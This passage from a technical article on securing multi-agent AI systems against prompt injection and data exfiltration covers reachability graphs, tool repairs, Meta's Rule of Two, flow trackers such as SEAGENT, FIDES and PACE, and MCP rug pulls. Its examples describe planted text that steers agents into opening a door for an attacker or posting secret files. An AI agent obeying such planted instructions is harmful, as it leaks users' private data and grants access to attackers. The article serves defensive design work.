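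Access edges don't help either, because the rule that uses them flagged no agent even before the repair. So the team needs to decide which way the edges point before it judges whether a cut worked.

### Which repairs delete an edge

A repair deletes an edge if something outside the model makes the transfer impossible. If information can still pass, the repair only weakens the edge, which should stay in the graph with a note.

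| Repair | Effect |
|---|---|
| Drop a tool | Deletes its edges, unless another tool can do the same thing |
| Split an agent | Deletes no path if the two halves can still message each other freely |
| Make a store one-way | Deletes the edge in the other direction |
| Pass only fixed-format fields | Weakens the edge |
| Restrict destinations | Removes the outbound label if no attacker can read any permitted destination; otherwise weakens the edge |
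| Require human approval | Weakens the edge |

**Dropping a tool.** Willison thinks the easiest part of the trifecta to remove is generally the ability to send data out. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed agents, found six teams that instead restricted agents to read-only operations. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing records, but the agent can still send data out through a read-only web fetch.

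*L3M* (2026) splits a research assistant into two agents. The private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access. The researcher agent can reach a few paper indexes but can't access any of the project's files. The private agent mails a question to the researcher, which mails back a summary.

The walk would still flag both agents, because the question can carry private data out and the summary can carry hostile text in. What the split does is make the leak measurable. If everything the private agent sends is padded to a fixed total of k bytes, then

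I(S; E | Z) ≤ 8k bits,

where S is the source code, E is everything the researcher sends out, Z is the public information, and I measures how much E reveals about S. The researcher can't reveal more about the code than it received, however much it browses. But 100 bytes is enough for six 16-character passwords, so the limit protects a large codebase much better than a short secret.

Neither agent would have an exfiltration path if the private agent stopped sending questions to the researcher. A person would set the researcher's topics, and the researcher would send summaries to the private agent but receive nothing from it. *Twin Agent* (2026) limits the hostile text instead. One agent reads untrusted content and passes bounded hints to a separate agent that takes privileged actions. The hints can still influence those actions, so the edge between the two agents stays in the graph.

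**Making a store one-way.** When both Triage and Records can read and write the notes, the walk flags Triage as well. Revoking either Triage's read access or Records' write access clears that flag. Records stays flagged because hostile text can still reach it from Triage. The store itself has to enforce the restriction, since an instruction in a prompt doesn't remove a permission.

Triage could pass Records two fixed-format fields, a ticket number and a category from a list, instead of free text. A choice among eight categories carries only three bits, too few to hold written instructions. But a short field can still do harm if it identifies a person or an account.

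Ji and colleagues showed that planted text can still cause harm when the sequence of tool calls is fixed. They tested CaMeL, a design that fixes the sequence using only the user's request. In their test, a homeowner asked an agent to let in their daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. Planted text in the message supplied the attacker's ID instead, so the agent followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access to the front door. At the support desk, a customer number copied from a ticket could cause the same problem, so the system should take the number from the sender's verified account.

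**Restricting destinations.** If Notifier could email only staff, mail would lose its outbound label. Restricting it to existing customers would not be enough, because an attacker can be a customer. Sophos, a security company, recommends sealed tools, in which a separate program holds the credentials, builds each request and limits where it can go. According to the version of its article published by SC Media, the author could find no project that offers this in full. The agent still chooses the parameters, so data can leak through them if an attacker can read what arrives at a permitted destination.

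**Requiring approval.** People approve dangerous requests, as the Anthropic test showed, so this repair reduces the chance of a leak without removing the path.

After any repair, the team should rerun the test that reproduced the leak and check that a permission or filter, rather than the model's own judgment, stopped the leak.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the choice of cut into a general design rule. An agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

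- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties within one session should not run autonomously. It needs at least human approval or another reliable form of validation. Property C is broader than the last part of the trifecta, so the rule also covers an agent that reads a hostile message and deletes files.

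Meta gives three ways to repair an email assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders (BC), run in a test environment with no sensitive data (AC), or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (AB). An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

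Checking the support desk's tool lists against the rule reveals no problem, because no agent has all three properties directly. But Records breaks the rule once the paths found by the walk are included, since it receives strangers' text through the notes and can send email through Notifier. Counting the properties by session has a similar weakness, because a fresh context window gives little protection if the agent loads a memory it wrote in the previous session.

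#### Do useful agents need all three?

Sophos objects that the abilities people want from agents (reading their data, understanding outside information and taking action) lead directly to the trifecta, and calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness". Duffield (2026), in *Escaping the Trifecta*, gives the example of an agent that starts work on every escalated bug ticket. It would struggle to fix production bugs without production data, or bugs involving outside systems without web search.

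Surveys suggest that such combinations are common. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 69.0% of systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data and 65.5% took in real-time user input. If both figures cover the same systems, at least 34.5% did both. The figures don't show how many had the full trifecta, because they don't cover outbound access and the users may all have been employees. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, says that every control reduces usefulness somewhat. Meta also accepts part of the objection, saying that background agents are hard to fit into the rule when asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

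Many jobs do need all three abilities, but they may not need them in the same session or without restrictions. The travel assistant in Meta's example searches the web and knows the user's private details, but it asks the user before each booking and opens only web addresses that trusted sources have returned.

The path through the support desk is harder to remove. Strangers write to the desk, and its purpose is to send customers information about their accounts. If the company wants those replies to be automatic, the path has to stay.

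### Tracking data on paths that have to stay

Runtime tracking leaves a path in place but controls what data moves along it. A program outside the model labels data when it enters the system, copies the labels to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each tool call. Reachability analysis has to treat every ticket as a possible leak, but a tracker can allow a reply about opening hours because no private data went into it.

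#### SEAGENT

SEAGENT compares its graph of the current run with a set of policies before each tool call. A policy can deny the call, allow it or ask the user. Ji and colleagues tested it with these rules, all of which deny the call:

| If information could have come from | The agent may not use |
|---|---|
| A tool that returns unfiltered outside content | A tool of moderate or high sensitivity that writes or executes |
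| A highly sensitive tool that returns personal data | The email sender |
| An unfiltered document database | Any tool above low sensitivity |
| An unverified agent | Any tool above low sensitivity |

SEAGENT allows anything that no policy matches, so these rules would miss private data in the address of a web fetch if someone had labelled the fetch as a low-sensitivity read. They could also stop the support desk from working, because SEAGENT would block every reply based on a ticket in the same run if the email sender counted as moderately sensitive.

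With these rules, no attack succeeded on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, two standard test sets. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence. In separate speed tests, policy checks took less than 6 milliseconds on average.

On ordinary tasks, SEAGENT wrongly blocked none of those that used one or two tools and 5.13% (two tasks) of those that used more. In both, an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this, but strangers can edit Wikipedia, so the label would be wrong.

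Usefulness was less consistent when the test included SEAGENT's memory component. Correctness fell from 74.39% to 50.00% on two-tool tasks, but rose by about 2 percentage points on one-tool tasks and about 11 on tasks with three or more tools.

The zero success rate depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. It was also measured on single agents. For multi-agent systems, Ji and colleagues demonstrated the defence on only one case, in which a malicious search agent sends a smart lock agent a request to open a door. Their larger multi-agent test measured speed and task success with enforcement off.

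SEAGENT's labels don't change while it runs. If Triage wrote a hostile note in one round and Records read it in another, the new graph wouldn't show where the note came from. Someone would have to label the notes store as unfiltered in advance.

#### Microsoft's data-flow middleware

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, experimental middleware for its Agent Framework. The design comes from the paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Each piece of content has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or user identity). Combined content gets the more restrictive label of each kind.

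In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public GitHub issue containing instructions to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. Reading the issue makes the agent's context untrusted. The agent can still open the file, but doing so makes the context private as well. The comment tool accepts only public content, so the middleware blocks the post. The agent also can't use a tool for writing files, because that tool isn't allowed to run in an untrusted context.

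By default, FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the main model. The main model receives a reference to the text, and a separate model with no tools summarises it. This requires an extra model call, and the main agent has to work from summaries.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the system can respond to a violation by blocking the call or requesting a person's approval. A dry-run mode tracks labels without blocking anything, so a team can see what enforcement would interrupt.

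The announcement says FIDES treats output from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, while the documentation says it treats that output as untrusted and public. Treating it as untrusted is better for stopping hostile instructions, but both defaults can expose secrets. If a developer forgets to label the customer database, its contents count as public, and a tool that accepts public content can send them out.

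The three confidentiality levels are also too coarse for the support desk, because none of them records whose data an item contains. An answer about an account would get the same label whether it was going to the customer it concerns or to someone else. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that list who may read each item. If one email is readable by Alex and Priya and another by Alex and Marco, a reply based on both is readable only by

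{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

At the support desk, each customer record could list that customer and the staff as readers. A customer could then receive their own details automatically, while a reply that included someone else's would need a member of staff. This is probably the best control for a path that has to stay, but it requires labeling every record and reliably matching each customer to an email address.

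#### Cutting at the last tool call

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) computes a minimum cut before every tool call. The graph includes everything the agent has done so far, but edges from past calls have infinite capacity because nobody can undo those calls, so the cut can only remove edges of the proposed call. PACE also checks whether the user's request authorised the action, since the path alone doesn't show whether the user requested an email or an attacker caused it.

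Across eight sets of tests, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Most of the security gain came from the authorisation check, not the cut. Attackers who adapted to the defence failed on all 30 targets, though their true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The tested version could restore calls that the cut had blocked, so the paper's strictest guarantee doesn't apply to it.

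### Does the layout of the network help?

Tracking has a side effect called label creep. Once an agent reads one sensitive item, the tracker may treat that agent, and any agent it messages, as sensitive from then on. As the label spreads, the tracker may block a lot of harmless work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much the arrangement of agents could reduce label creep.

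The main experiments used 1,000 random tasks. Each had 20 tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others. In the basic setup, five agents shared each task's calls, 4 to 20 of which were sensitive. An agent became sensitive when it made a sensitive call or received information from a sensitive agent, and it stayed sensitive afterward. Utility loss was the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, since a policy might block those calls.

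The simulation covered ten layouts, including a ring, a star with a central orchestrator, a hierarchy, several random networks and a mesh in which every agent could message every other. The ideal layout had only the links each task needed.

Denser networks lost less utility. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96. The ideal layout was left out because it changed with each task. The correlation shows that loss almost always fell as density rose, but not by how much. With four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout, the hierarchy 4 and the ring 3.

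Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 also reduced the loss, because each agent's separate context partly contained the spread. However, it raised the number of links to monitor in a mesh from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents reduced the loss in every layout, but it helped the ideal layout most, which widened the gap between it and the others.

Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparse random network can come close to a mesh with far fewer links. Their example would have 70% fewer links on average, but that average includes networks with disconnected agents, which the simulation rejected. The network they tested had a density of 0.7, so it had only 30% fewer links than a mesh.

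The simulation didn't use a language model, so the results don't show whether real agents would finish these tasks or resist an attack. It also had no way to lower a label. In practice, a staff member could approve a reply for release, which would stop some of the label creep. The loss figures include every sensitive call, though a real policy would allow many of them.

#### Why more links help here and hurt in the walk

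In the simulation, the pairs of agents that need to exchange information are fixed. If two of them have no direct link, their messages pass through other agents, which then become sensitive. Adding a direct link prevents this. In a reachability check, however, an attacker may use any link, so adding a link can create a path but never remove one.

Suppose Records needs to send customer details to a new Billing agent and can reach it only through Web. Web then receives private data it has no use for. A direct link from Records to Billing keeps the details away from Web when the agents behave as intended, but the reachability walk still flags Web as long as the link from Records to Web remains, so the team has to delete that link as well as add the direct one.

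The ideal layout had no unnecessary links, yet its utility loss was the same as the mesh's. This shows that density helped only because it provided direct links between the agents that need to communicate. A real system that handles many kinds of task would need the links for all of them, so it would be denser than the ideal layout for any one task.

### When to run the check again

A small change elsewhere can make a repaired system dangerous again. Suppose the support desk cuts notes → Records, and an administrator later lets the Web agent update the handbook. Text from a hostile web page can now reach Records through the handbook, and the walk flags Records and Notifier again. If the team had disconnected the customer database instead, the same change would have been harmless.

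These changes should trigger a new run:

| Change | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A new tool | It can add labels and edges |
| A changed permission | Read access may have become write access, which adds an arrow in the other direction |
| A new message channel | It can connect agents that had no path between them |
| A changed tool description | The old labels may be wrong, and the new text may contain instructions for the agent |

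A new permanent exception is another reason to repeat the analysis. SEAGENT lets users always allow a pattern it has flagged, and that exception overrides the policy in later runs. Changes that only remove edges or labels don't require an immediate repeat, because they can't create a finding.

Tool descriptions are easy to forget because the team running the agents may not control them. In a "rug pull", the operator of an MCP server changes its tools' behavior or descriptions after the server passes a security review. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, reports that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Changes are common even without an attacker. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its initial sample and withdrawn another 22.1%.

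Pinning a server to one version doesn't catch every change in how its tools behave. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools gave responses that differed from the originals, even though every server still reported the same version number. One of the seven reports current conditions, so some of these changes are probably harmless. In a simulated rug pull, verifying tools before use reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

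*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of an MCP registry, recommends tying each approval to the exact content the reviewer saw and regularly checking everything else. Focusing those checks on servers that have changed before would miss too many new changes.

A team can apply the same idea to the whole graph. It saves a hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool's description and input format and of each agent's permissions. A script checks the current versions against these hashes before every deployment, and also on a schedule for remote servers. If anything has changed, the team suspends approval until someone reviews the labels and reruns the walk. A start-up check like Bernstein's would also catch some new tools, but not a new path between agents.

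Changes to an agent's own code also need review. Blue41, which sells runtime monitoring, warns that a code change can open a data flow that no policy covers, because labels declared in advance cover only what a developer expected. This is a good reason to rebuild the inventory from time to time as well as compare hashes, since comparing hashes can't reveal a connection that was never in the inventory.
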